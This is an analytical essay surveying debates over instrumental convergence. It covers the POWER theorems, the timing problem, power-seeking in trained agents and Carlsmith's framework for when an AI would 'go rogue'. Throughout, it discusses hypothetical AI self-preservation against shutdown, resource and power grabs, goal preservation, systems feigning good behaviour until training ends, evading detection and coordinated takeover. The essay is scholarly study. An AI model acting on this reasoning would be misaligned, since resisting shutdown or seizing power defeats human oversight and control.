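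Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Even for these goals, it may be better to have extreme resources than moderate ones but worse to pursue them, because the attempt is harder and can fail more disastrously.

Sharadin is right that "more resources would help" doesn't settle what an agent has reason to do. But expected utility theory compares each option with all the others, so a proponent can state the argument without mentioning promotion, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares do in their theorem. The probability of success can also be a poor guide for open-ended goals, which an agent can achieve to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose a robot can either deliver 100 cups of coffee for certain or try to seize every café in the city, which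 has a 1 per cent chance of delivering a million cups and otherwise delivers none. If its goal is to deliver at least 100 cups, it should take the certain option. If every extra cup matters as much as the last, it should try to seize the cafés, because that delivers 10,000 cups on average.

The gum example is also open to doubt, since a million dollars might help slightly if the shop had just closed. The dispute is then about how strong a reason an agent has to pursue something that might help, and Sharadin argues in a companion paper that such reasons are probably very weak. Other goals may also outweigh them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's final goals without serving those goals taken together.

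### The timing problem

Bostrom and Omohundro expect an agent to protect its final goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, choosing your ends for good reasons. They argue that the instrumental convergence thesis can rely only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are.

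A critic of Southan, Ward and Semler gives a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that her goal will vanish overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and stops painting the next morning because she no longer wants a blue wall. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time, because she did what her goal required on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

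This has some support from a common view of instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that people are incoherent if they have an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, but don't intend to take that means. On the "wide-scope" view, they can become coherent by intending the means, giving up the belief, or giving up the end. The supplement also describes an objection to this view, that these three options don't seem equally rational.

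The critic replies that Marian acts irrationally on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one unless she presses it. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this reply, which they call the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something your goal will require. They make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because by the time the wall goes unpainted, painting it is no longer Marian's goal. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in not taking the necessary means, not in the later failure.

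Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the standard argument for the critic's side. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might consider devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, its goal is still paperclips, so it will judge each option by how many paperclips would result. Keeping its current goal will usually produce more paperclips. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as an ultimatum from a more powerful AI ordering the machine to change its goal.

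The disagreement is easier to see if we ask how an agent evaluates its future. Suppose a robot can deliver ten drinks a day for two days and now wants to deliver coffee. Tonight it can keep that goal, switch to delivering tea, or switch to a goal of standing still that would give it 1,000 points tomorrow:

| How the robot evaluates its options | Keep coffee | Switch to tea | Switch to standing still |
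|---|---|---|---|
| Today only, by its present goal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both days, by its present goal | **20** | 10 | 10 |
| Each day by the goal it has on that day | 20 | 20 | **1,010** |

The robot in the first row doesn't care whether its goal changes, and the one in the last row would switch to the easiest goal it could find. Only the robot in the middle row, which judges the future by its present preferences, protects its goal. The agents in Gallow's and Tarsney's models judge the future in the same way.

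In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, readers argued that the paper must be about robots of the first or last kind. Southan denied this and said the argument doesn't depend on any particular utility function or predict what an agent will do. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The paper claims only that giving up the goal isn't irrational.

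That concession limits what the argument can show. Bostrom's thesis is about what agents are likely to do, and they may be likely to protect their goals even if nothing requires them to. One reader argued that developers will probably build AI systems of the middle kind. People are roughly like this, the reader said, current systems seem to be a bit like this, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that are different. Southan found this plausible, but replied that this argument concerns the systems people are likely to build. The original thesis was supposed to cover any superintelligence, however alien.

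People seem to have goals of both kinds. Someone on a diet might gladly take a pill that removed a craving for cake, but few parents would take one that stopped them caring about their children, even if they would never regret it. The timing argument works well for the craving but is much less convincing for a goal like Marian's, which is about the wall and not about satisfying whatever desires she happens to have. The same reasoning would also seem to apply to shutdown, since a robot that is off has no goals left to fail at. If a robot has an instrumental reason to stay on until it has delivered the coffee, it probably also has a reason to keep wanting to deliver it.

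### Whether the thesis is too vague to test

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, an October post on the forum LessWrong, Arepo (2026) argues more generally that writers have used the term so loosely that the thesis may never have made a real prediction. Arepo suspects that no definition can fix this, and argues that the thesis predicts AI behaviour poorly even on the best interpretation Arepo can find. Arepo also counts it among sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, which have usually turned out wrong, and recommends replacing it with a framework better grounded in evidence.

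Bostrom's wording is vague. "A wide range" of goals could mean most goals or just many, he gives no probability for "likely", and pursuing resources could mean anything from buying a battery to conquering a continent. Supporters can therefore count almost any behaviour as a success for the thesis, citing a robot that resists shutdown as confirmation and treating one that doesn't as an exception.

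Turner partly agrees about the early discussions. In a *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he writes that the 2019 exchange between Russell, LeCun and others lacked formal grounding, and that he wouldn't introduce anyone to the subject with it. He thinks his own definitions have since supplied that grounding. They do make the thesis precise, as do Gallow's and Tarsney's, but each in a different way. A majority within every orbit, a chance above one in *n* and a chance above one half are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

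Proponents can also explain the basic idea without probabilities. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the website GreaterWrong, uses the example of finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that technologically advanced aliens had built it without knowing its purpose, because many possible purposes would lead to such a machine. This claim is meaningful, and people often rely on similar ones. A shopkeeper can predict that customers will accept their change without knowing what any of them will spend it on. That prediction is also sweeping and requires no research into customers' goals, so the poor record of such predictions in general isn't a strong argument against instrumental convergence.

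The shopkeeper's prediction is reliable partly because taking the change requires no sacrifice. Predictions about AI systems become less certain when getting the useful thing requires a sacrifice or is forbidden, but researchers could still test them. They could give robots a wide variety of tasks and let each robot learn that somebody will switch it off, either before it can finish or just afterwards. If the robots avoid shutdown for instrumental reasons, they should interfere with the switch more often when shutdown would come before they can finish, whatever their task. If they interfere equally often in both cases, they probably have some other motive, such as a habit picked up in training. If they hardly ever interfere, the usefulness of staying on wasn't enough to make them act.

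## Whether the theorems apply to trained AI systems

Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, a program with an enormous number of adjustable values. They change those values slightly according to how well the network's output scores, and don't write in a goal the way a theorist assigns a reward function. The theorems about POWER describe agents that choose perfectly, and they give every reward function in an orbit the same weight. They can therefore predict what a trained system will do only if it has something like a goal and if training is roughly as likely to produce any one goal in an orbit as any other. Turner and colleagues left extending the results from optimal policies to learned ones for later work.

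### Tendencies without perfect choices

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that an agent can have the same tendencies without choosing perfectly. The paper treats decision-making as a procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice.

Their small example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. The player can run into a ghost and die at once, or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A player that picks the ending with the highest utility dies in the two cases where death is worth 10, and survives in the other four. We can make the same count for players that choose differently:

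| How the player chooses | Death more likely | Survival more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending with the highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The ending with the lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random among endings worth at least 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| At random among all three endings | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always death | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The player in the second row always picks the ending it values least, and it survives as often as the player in the first.

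Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure "retargetable" if swapping parts of its setting can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. For example, when death is worth 10, we can swap that 10 with the utility of the cherry or of the apple, and a player that maximises utility will then survive. Suppose that for every setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes, *n* different swaps produce settings that favour the larger set, and no two of the resulting settings are the same. Their main theorem then implies that in every orbit, at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller. In this example *n* is 2, and four settings favour survival while two favour death.

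The setting doesn't have to be a goal. Suppose a player has a dial numbered from 1 to 6 and dies only if it is set to 1. Five of the six settings lead to survival, although the player isn't maximising anything. The theorem also covers a simple learner that tries different actions, estimates their rewards and then keeps taking the one that looks best. It doesn't cover the player in the last row of the table, because changing the utilities has no effect on what that player does.

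Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge as a more complicated case. In this Atari game, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys and other items. After a thousand steps, the player could be looking at far more different screens outside the first room than inside it. A perfect planner with a random reward for each possible final screen would therefore nearly always leave the room.

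A real learning algorithm is retargetable only if it can find the alternative outcomes by exploring. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could draw it elsewhere. A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms and find a sword. If a high reward for keys kept that algorithm in the first room, swapping the rewards for keys and swords would make it leave to get the sword.

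Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a method is useful partly because developers can point it at many tasks. They thought the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn anything as complicated as staying on against their designers' wishes, not because they had no incentive to. If so, agents will become more dangerous as they become more capable.

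The result depends on whether the settings are about outcomes or actions. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down a ladder, and it has four other moves. If it has random rewards for final outcomes, it will usually climb down, since most outcomes require it to be alive. If it has random rewards for the five moves, it will climb down only a fifth of the time. Training might give an AI system rules about actions, such as always asking before entering a room, and counting outcomes would then be a poor guide to what it does.

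Like the earlier theorems, this one doesn't establish which setting developers will choose, so Thorstad's objection about shuffled rewards applies to it too. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build power-seeking agents.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They start from the premise that an agent's behaviour in training usually fits more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

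Krakovna and Kramar, who worked at DeepMind, argue as follows:

1. The agent learns a goal in training, which we can represent as a reward function. It may differ from the one the developers used.
2. This goal comes from the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal.
3. After training, the agent enters a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. Neither the shutdown state nor any state it can reach by carrying on appeared in training.
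4. Training therefore put no limits on the rewards of these states. If we shuffle those rewards among themselves, the new goal still fits everything the agent did in training.
5. Suppose that one of the compatible goals makes shutdown the best choice. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some of the other states again and again. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these states, carrying on becomes better.
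6. If there are *n* states of this kind, there are *n* different swaps. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least *n* compatible goals favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown.

Suppose somebody moves a robot trained in a café to a warehouse it has never seen. It can shut down, or go to a loading bay and stay there for ever. At a discount rate of 0.9, staying in the bay is worth ten times the reward for one visit. If the reward is 0.8 for shutting down and 0.05 for the bay, staying in the bay is worth only 0.5, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the rewards, shutting down is worth 0.05 and staying in the bay is worth 8, so it goes there. With three places where it can stay for ever, at least 75 per cent of the goals that favour one choice over the other favour not shutting down. With 99 places, at least 99 per cent do.

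The discount rate has to be high enough for repeated visits to matter. If the robot needed three steps to reach the bay and had a discount rate of 0.5, all its future visits together would count for only half a visit, and the swap might not change its choice.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, and their result depends heavily on this. Suppose the robot can go straight to any of three places and stay there, and has a discount rate of 0.9. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, it carries on more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If they are random numbers between −1 and 0, it shuts down about 86 per cent of the time, because it receives the negative reward for shutdown only once but would receive the one for staying somewhere at every step. The argument therefore holds for an agent that expects to gain from carrying on, but it can reverse for one that expects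 to lose.

Another assumption is that the agent can't return to any state it encountered in training. A real robot could often drive back to the café. This breaks the proof, but it probably wouldn't make the robot more willing to shut down, since it could return to rewards it already liked. Developers could break the proof more usefully by including shutdown in the training. The reward for shutdown would then have to fit the robot's behaviour, so we couldn't freely swap it with other rewards. But the robot might still learn that shutdown is acceptable only in cafés.

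### Whether training draws goals evenly

The most criticized assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that counting arguments of this general kind would also wrongly predict that neural networks can't learn anything beyond their training examples.

Suppose a network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and we then show it 20 new photos. There are 1,048,576 ways to label them, and each is compatible with perfect performance in training. If training picked one of these at random, the network would label half of the photos correctly on average, and 18 or more only about once in 5,000 tries. Real networks often label nearly all such photos correctly, so training must strongly favour some of these labellings over others.

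This is a good reason not to treat *n*/(*n* + 1) as the probability that a trained system will avoid shutdown, but it doesn't show that training favours the goals developers want. The CoinRun agent didn't learn a random goal, but it still learned the wrong one, perhaps because "run to the end" is easier to learn than "find the coin". To predict whether a system will accept shutdown, we need to know which goals training favours, and neither side can find that out by counting.

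Turner made a similar objection to Krakovna in 2023, using the example of a network that steers a mouse through a maze. In training, the mouse earned a reward only for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in a five-by-five-square area at the top right. A goal chosen uniformly at random from those compatible with this training could reward anything in new mazes, such as sitting in the bottom-left square, and very few such goals would lead the mouse reliably to the cheese or the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained network tended to steer the mouse towards the top right, and sometimes towards the cheese. Turner had predicted this by asking what had usually accompanied the reward.

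Krakovna agreed that sampling uniformly at random does not predict a network's behaviour in general, but replied that it might still be possible to predict power-seeking. For example, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to reach the corner both need to keep moving. This is plausible, but it relies on the informal argument that power is useful for most goals, including those that training produces, and the proof no longer supports it.

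Turner also doubts that trained networks have goals of the right kind. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal that changes the network, and nothing guarantees that the network will represent that reward or try to get more of it. Turner and Tadepalli accept this in a footnote, and they speculate that capable agents will pursue goals represented inside the network. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, takes goals more seriously and traces worries about misalignment to "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified.

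A system could have such a tendency without maximising a single reward function. The mouse seemed to respond to both the cheese and the corner, with different strengths in different places. It might still avoid being trapped. The theorems don't cover a mixture of habits like this unless someone shows that it is retargetable over outcomes, so we would have to study the mouse's behaviour to find out.

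### The argument from misalignment

Many people worry about power-seeking for a reason that doesn't depend on counting goals. Thorstad calls it the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that people will soon deploy many AI systems whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. The second is that such systems would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Together, they lead to the catastrophic pursuit claim.

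Thorstad points out that the word "misaligned" covers very different cases. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument depends on systems that give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs that harm. For instance, a robot might count human disempowerment as a loss of 100 and each extra cup of coffee as a gain of 1. It would then disempower people to gain 1,000 cups, but not to gain 50.

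One way developers could produce bad goals is by rewarding the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for seeing fewer dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a more serious case, in which people tell a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs.

The second problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere, as in CoinRun. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and neglected the chests. Such goals may also be hard to detect, since networks are difficult to interpret and a system with the goal of disempowering people would have a reason to hide it.

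Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen but doubts that they will become catastrophic. Russell's example assumes a machine that takes its instructions extremely literally, which language models don't do. Thorstad told GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It suggested sensible strategies, and when Thorstad proposed infecting everyone with tumours, it refused because this would cause unnecessary harm. It also explained why it would be a mistake to hoard keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad adds that training on a very wide range of situations should leave fewer ways for a goal to go wrong, and that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to one that would lead a system to disempower humanity.

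In the dissertation, Turner gives the common reply that an AI could know what people want without wanting the same things. Thorstad again grants that this is possible but asks for a reason to expect it.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, gives a reason to distrust evidence from conversations. He thinks the part of a model that talks to users, and seems eager to obey them, doesn't control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to Friedrich von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who reassured the Soviets, probably sincerely, and learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. If models are like this, GPT-4o's rejection of the tumour plan could be sincere and still be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent in a laboratory.

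Yudkowsky bases this mainly on his own use of two models from the summer of 2026, Fable 5 and Sol 5.6. It is a good objection to relying on a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't establish the catastrophic pursuit claim. A system that ignores part of an instruction while writing code is very different from one that would sacrifice humanity for its goal. Thorstad's point about broad training also still holds, as long as the training covers what systems do as well as what they say.

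Carlsmith (2025) takes a position between these two in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". A coffee robot might have strange preferences about floor tiles and still hand over control whenever somebody asks. Developers would then need a system to behave well in situations where it could do great harm, which is easier than giving it a perfect copy of human values. However, those situations are also the hardest to rehearse.

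### Most goals and most plans

Some proponents argue that we needn't know much about a system's goals, because the danger lies in the tasks we set it. In 2023, Rob Bensinger of MIRI made this argument by imagining that we pick a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some extremely ambitious result, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Shorter plans are more likely to be picked. Bensinger thinks carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone.

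Turner answers that Bensinger's claim is a different thesis from instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is about what most *goals* favour, whereas Bensinger claims that most *successful plans* for a very hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". Either could be true without the other. Most goals might favour keeping a battery charged even if no successful plan for any of them hurt anybody. It might also be that few goals require a very hard task, but that most successful plans for that task are dangerous.

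Turner also argues that both claims depend on how an AI chooses, which he calls its "psychology". Suppose a hundred plans would let a robot deliver 1,000 cups of coffee by noon, and 95 of them involve stealing beans from the café next door. A robot that picks one of these plans at random will steal 95 per cent of the time, while a robot that has the same plans available but rejects any involving theft will never steal. If the second robot draws plans at random, it will have to look at 20 successful ones on average to find an honest one.

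The world determines how much honesty lowers the robot's chance of success. If the best plan has a 99 per cent chance of success and the best honest plan has a 90 per cent chance, honesty lowers the chance by 9 percentage points. Researchers call this kind of loss an "alignment tax". If every successful plan required theft, the danger would come from the task itself. In all other cases, we have to know whether the robot will accept the lower chance of success.

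A reader of Turner's argument responded with a comparison from physics, in which an open sliding door connects two equal containers of gas. When you close the door, you won't trap more than 55 per cent of the molecules on one side, because very few arrangements of the gas are that uneven. You could in principle trap that many by tracking the molecules and moving the door extremely fast, but counting the arrangements still gives a good explanation of why you will fail.

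The comparison shows that Turner's point doesn't refute Bensinger. Counting plans might be a good first guide to what real AI systems will do, even though a different design could behave otherwise. That depends on how closely those systems resemble a person casually closing the door. Training on human writing and human feedback gives AI systems strong preferences between plans, which gas molecules don't have. Turner allows that a weaker claim could be right, namely that training a system hard enough for success will tend to make it choose dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

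These arguments reflect a large change in Turner's view of his own theorems. In his 2022 dissertation, he put the probability that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent unless the field changed course, and wrote that his theory helped to explain the stakes. In the 2023 exchange with Krakovna, he regretted spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking work and said that he sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. He thought that describing goals as reward functions had made readers worse at reasoning about real systems. He hasn't concluded that the mathematics is wrong or that advanced AI will be safe. He now thinks that the theorems apply to certain ways of making decisions, and that anyone who uses them to predict what an AI will do has to argue that it makes decisions in one of those ways.

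### Training that rewards gaining resources

Proponents can argue that training favours power-seeking directly, because gaining resources helps agents complete long and difficult tasks. This argument doesn't require them to assume that training picks goals at random. Suppose developers train a robot on a thousand different jobs in an office building. None of the jobs is about keys, but in 700 of them the robot does better if it first gets a master key. Training will strengthen whatever leads the robot to get the key, and the robot may do the same in a new building.

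Turner's dissertation describes a larger version of this. In that scenario, researchers train agents together on a wide range of tasks, and the agents come to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions with other AIs because such behaviour improved their performance. Turner calls the scenario implausibly specific, but the mechanism doesn't require that goals be drawn evenly or that agents choose perfectly. Belrose and Pope's objection also has less force here, because the argument is about which goals training favours.

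*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes another way training could strengthen such goals. A system with ambitious goals that conflict with its supervisors' would behave well while it expected them to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, so training would reinforce the goals that led to the good behaviour. Once the system noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. This argument requires a system that already has broad goals and can reason about its own training, so it better explains how such goals might last than how they arise.

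Whether the simpler argument, that resources are useful, applies to a trained system depends on what its training rewards and penalises. If the robot loses points whenever it takes a key without permission, it may learn to ask. It would still seek the key, because the key helps with most of the office jobs, but in a way that leaves people in control. This would support the claim that AI systems pursue resources, but not the claim that the pursuit ends in catastrophe.

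Penalties work less well if supervisors miss some violations. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for taking the key and loses 30 if somebody notices. Taking it then raises the robot's expected score whenever the chance of detection is below one in three. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that a system that understands a safety rule may still learn to treat it as an obstacle when training rewards completing the mission.

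### Power-seeking that serves no goal

The robot in the office building might end up seeking master keys even when it has no job to do. Similarly, training had made the agent that neglected its chests value keys for their own sake. Keys were useful only for opening chests, so an instrumental goal, in the terms of Bostrom's thesis, had become a final one.

In November, Taylor (2026) argued in *Misguided power-seeking* that AI systems could come to seek power like this, as a tendency that serves no further goal. One possible cause is reinforcement learning. Another is the way language models take on personas. A model that learns from human writing can imitate many kinds of character, and later training makes some more likely to appear. Ambitious and domineering people are common in that writing. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on 6,000 examples of a scheming, power-seeking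 character in a workplace, and the model then sought power in other settings too.

Taylor is especially concerned about systems with uneven abilities. Developers can easily train a model on tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer. It is much harder to teach a model to judge whether a break-in would help a long plan succeed. A model could therefore be excellent at the dangerous steps but very bad at strategy. For example, it might cut off a city's electricity as part of a hopeless plan to take over the country.

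Most accounts of AI takeover involve a system that waits until it has at least a reasonable chance of winning. Taylor thinks misguided attempts could come earlier, because they require less ability, and recommends more effort to limit what AI systems can do. This seems right if such tendencies are common, though the argument so far shows only that training could produce them.

If Taylor is right, some power-seeking by AI systems will be poor evidence for instrumental convergence, even if the systems learned to seek power because it was useful in training. The reason a system seeks power matters most when power isn't worth the effort. A robot that wants the master key only to deliver coffee will leave it alone if the receptionist offers to open the doors, or if an attempt to take it would probably fail. A robot that wants keys for their own sake may refuse the receptionist's offer, and one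 that can't judge its chances may try to take the key even when it is likely to fail.

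## When taking power pays better than trade or restraint

A robot that wants a master key only to make deliveries has to compare taking the key with alternatives such as asking for it or going without. Economists have long studied similar choices, and one of their results closely resembles the instrumental convergence thesis.

### Turnpike theory

Turnpike theory concerns the best way to build up wealth over a long period. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, trace it to a memorandum that the economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1949. Samuelson and two colleagues later compared it to driving on a highway, or turnpike. On a long journey, it's worth going out of your way to reach the highway, staying on it for most of the distance and leaving it near your destination, but the detour isn't worthwhile for a trip to the next street.

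In the original version, a planner starts with stocks of goods and wants to end up with as much as possible in some chosen proportions, such as mostly wheat or mostly steel. The highway is the mix of goods that can grow together at the fastest steady rate. If the plan is long enough, the best way to reach any of these ends is to stay close to that mix nearly all the time.

Suppose three investors have $1,000 each. One wants a boat, one wants paintings and one wants wine. A fund grows at 10 per cent a year, but moving money into it takes six months, turning the money into a boat, paintings or wine takes another six, and the money earns nothing during those months. The fund is useless to all three if they plan for one year. If they plan for 20 years, all three should keep their money in the fund for 19 years, which gives each about $6,116 to spend. We can therefore predict what they will do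 for 95 per cent of the time without knowing what any of them wants.

The economist Lionel McKenzie later distinguished early, middle and late turnpikes. In an early turnpike, plans with the same starting stocks but different target stocks stay close together at first. In a middle turnpike, plans that differ at both ends stay close together in between. In a late turnpike, plans without an end date approach one another in the distant future. The early turnpike is the closest to Bostrom's thesis, because it lets us predict an agent's first steps without knowing its goal. Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory as an earlier study of convergent behaviour.

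This is good support for the claim that patient agents will accumulate resources, but only if they care mainly about what they have at the end. In later versions of the theory, people also consume goods along the way, and the best path is the one with the greatest lasting benefit, which may involve no growth. Khan and Piazza give conditions under which the planner of a forest should spend most of a long plan near the arrangement with the highest sustainable yield of timber, even if the planner has to hand the forest back in its original state.

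Turnpike theory also has only one planner. It assumes a rational agent and derives what that agent should accumulate, whereas Omohundro used economics to argue that machines would become rational agents. Neither shows whether the agent will get its resources by working, trading or stealing.

### A certain share or a gamble on everything

Suppose an AI system can either cooperate with people and receive 1 per cent of all resources for certain, or try to seize power, with a 0.5 probability of getting everything and a 0.5 probability of getting nothing.

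The best choice depends on how much the AI values additional resources. If its utility is linear, each extra unit is worth as much as the last, as it might be for a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Cooperating is then worth 0.01 and the grab 0.5, so the AI makes the grab. If its utility from a share *x* of all resources is instead x/(x + 0.001), a thousandth of all resources already gives it about half its maximum utility. Cooperating is then worth about 0.91 and the grab about 0.50, so the AI cooperates.

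Both agents would rather have everything than 1 per cent, so the usefulness claim is true of both. The difference is in how much they are willing to risk. The easily satisfied agent also changes its mind if the grab is safe enough:

| Chance that the grab succeeds | Linear utility: cooperate | Linear utility: grab | Easily satisfied: cooperate | Easily satisfied: grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.01** | 0.005 | **0.909** | 0.005 |
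| 50% | 0.01 | **0.50** | **0.909** | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | **0.99** | 0.909 | **0.989** |

The agent with linear utility attempts the grab whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent, while the easily satisfied agent does so only above 91 per cent. People could also prevent a grab by offering the agent a larger share. If the grab had a 99 per cent chance of success, just over 9 per cent would be enough for the easily satisfied agent, but the agent with linear utility would want more than 99 per cent. Tarsney similarly expects convergence to predict behaviour best where agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

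### Carlsmith's framework

In 2025, Carlsmith gave a more general account of when an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. He thinks many writers, including himself in his 2021 report, moved too quickly from the claim that an AI has *some* reason to seek power to the claim that it will.

Some of Carlsmith's conditions concern the AI's ability to plan. It has to think of going rogue, choose its actions by planning, and stick to its plan long enough to carry it out. It also has to care about some result in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might benefit from hacking into more computers, but it might not have time. He thinks developers are likely to build AI systems that meet these conditions, or come close, because companies want systems that can complete long projects.

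He finds it much less clear that going rogue would be an AI's best option. That depends on its chance of success and on four other things:

- **Satisfaction** is how much the AI values its best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- **Ambition** is how much it values the power it would gain.
- **Inhibition** is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, such as lying.
- **Failure aversion** is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

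Carlsmith doesn't assume that the AI calculates expected utilities exactly, but we can write a simple version of his framework as if it did. If *p* is the chance of success, the AI goes rogue when:

p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company by hacking into its payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose her ambition is 100, her inhibition 20, her failure aversion 60 and her satisfaction with her present life 30. At even odds, the theft is worth 0.5 × (100 − 20) − 0.5 × 60, or 10, which is less than 30, so she stays honest. If she had a 95 per cent chance of success, it would be worth 73 and she would steal the money.

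Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" if an attempt would very probably succeed, in which case the AI's aversion to failure hardly matters. If the AI also has many different ways to take power, it may find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. For example, an AI that refuses to lie could mislead people with true statements. A slight preference for having taken over the world would then be enough to motivate the attempt. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI takeover are mostly about this situation, in which a single machine has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

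An AI that could easily take power may have only one way to do it. For example, if a robot could certainly gain control of a café, but only by lying to the manager, a strong dislike of lying would stop it. Carlsmith suggests that developers might block most of an AI's routes to power if they could give it firm inhibitions against lying, manipulating and hacking.

When power-seeking is not easy, each of the five quantities matters, and developers can try to change any of them. Carlsmith divides their methods into "motivation control", which changes what an AI wants, and "option control", which changes what it can do. Societies use both against crime. Parents teach children that stealing is wrong, and shops lock their doors. Developers could, for example, give an AI better prospects if it cooperates, or make an escape attempt less likely to succeed. An AI would also have less reason to fight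 a war if it could win only by destroying most of what it wanted to control.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI will have a decisive advantage if AI improves very quickly. He doesn't think this is certain, because people will probably already have many slightly weaker AI systems helping them guard against the stronger one. But those systems might join a takeover or independently stop following instructions.

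Anyone who argues that several AI systems would take over together has to explain why they would all want power, how they would coordinate, and why they wouldn't prefer a deal that included people. The systems would also have to share the proceeds. In the earlier example, if ten AI systems with linear utility divided everything equally after a successful takeover, the attempt would be worth 0.05 to each. That is a tenth of what it would be worth to a single AI, but still five times the value of cooperating.

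### Whether competition selects for power-seeking

Even if few AI systems had goals that favoured taking power, competition might make such systems more common, as when the café chain keeps reordering its most productive robots. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a similar argument.

He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires DNA. AI systems meet the first because companies build many different ones, the second because developers base new systems on old ones, and the third because people copy successful systems and abandon others.

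Hendrycks argues that the AI systems that spread fastest will tend to be selfish, meaning that they act in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI only not to get caught. The second AI has all the first one's options and more. If it uses them well, its company will earn more and others will copy it. Companies that insist on checking every decision will also lose business to those that let their AI systems act alone. Hendrycks expects AI systems to gain money, authority and control of other systems in this way, and to become hard to switch off once people depend on them.

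AI generations could also be very short. Suppose a rule-breaking design starts with 1 per cent of the market and makes 5 per cent more copies than its rivals in each generation. It would have half the market after about 94 generations. People would have about 94 years to respond if a generation takes a year, but less than two years if it takes a week.

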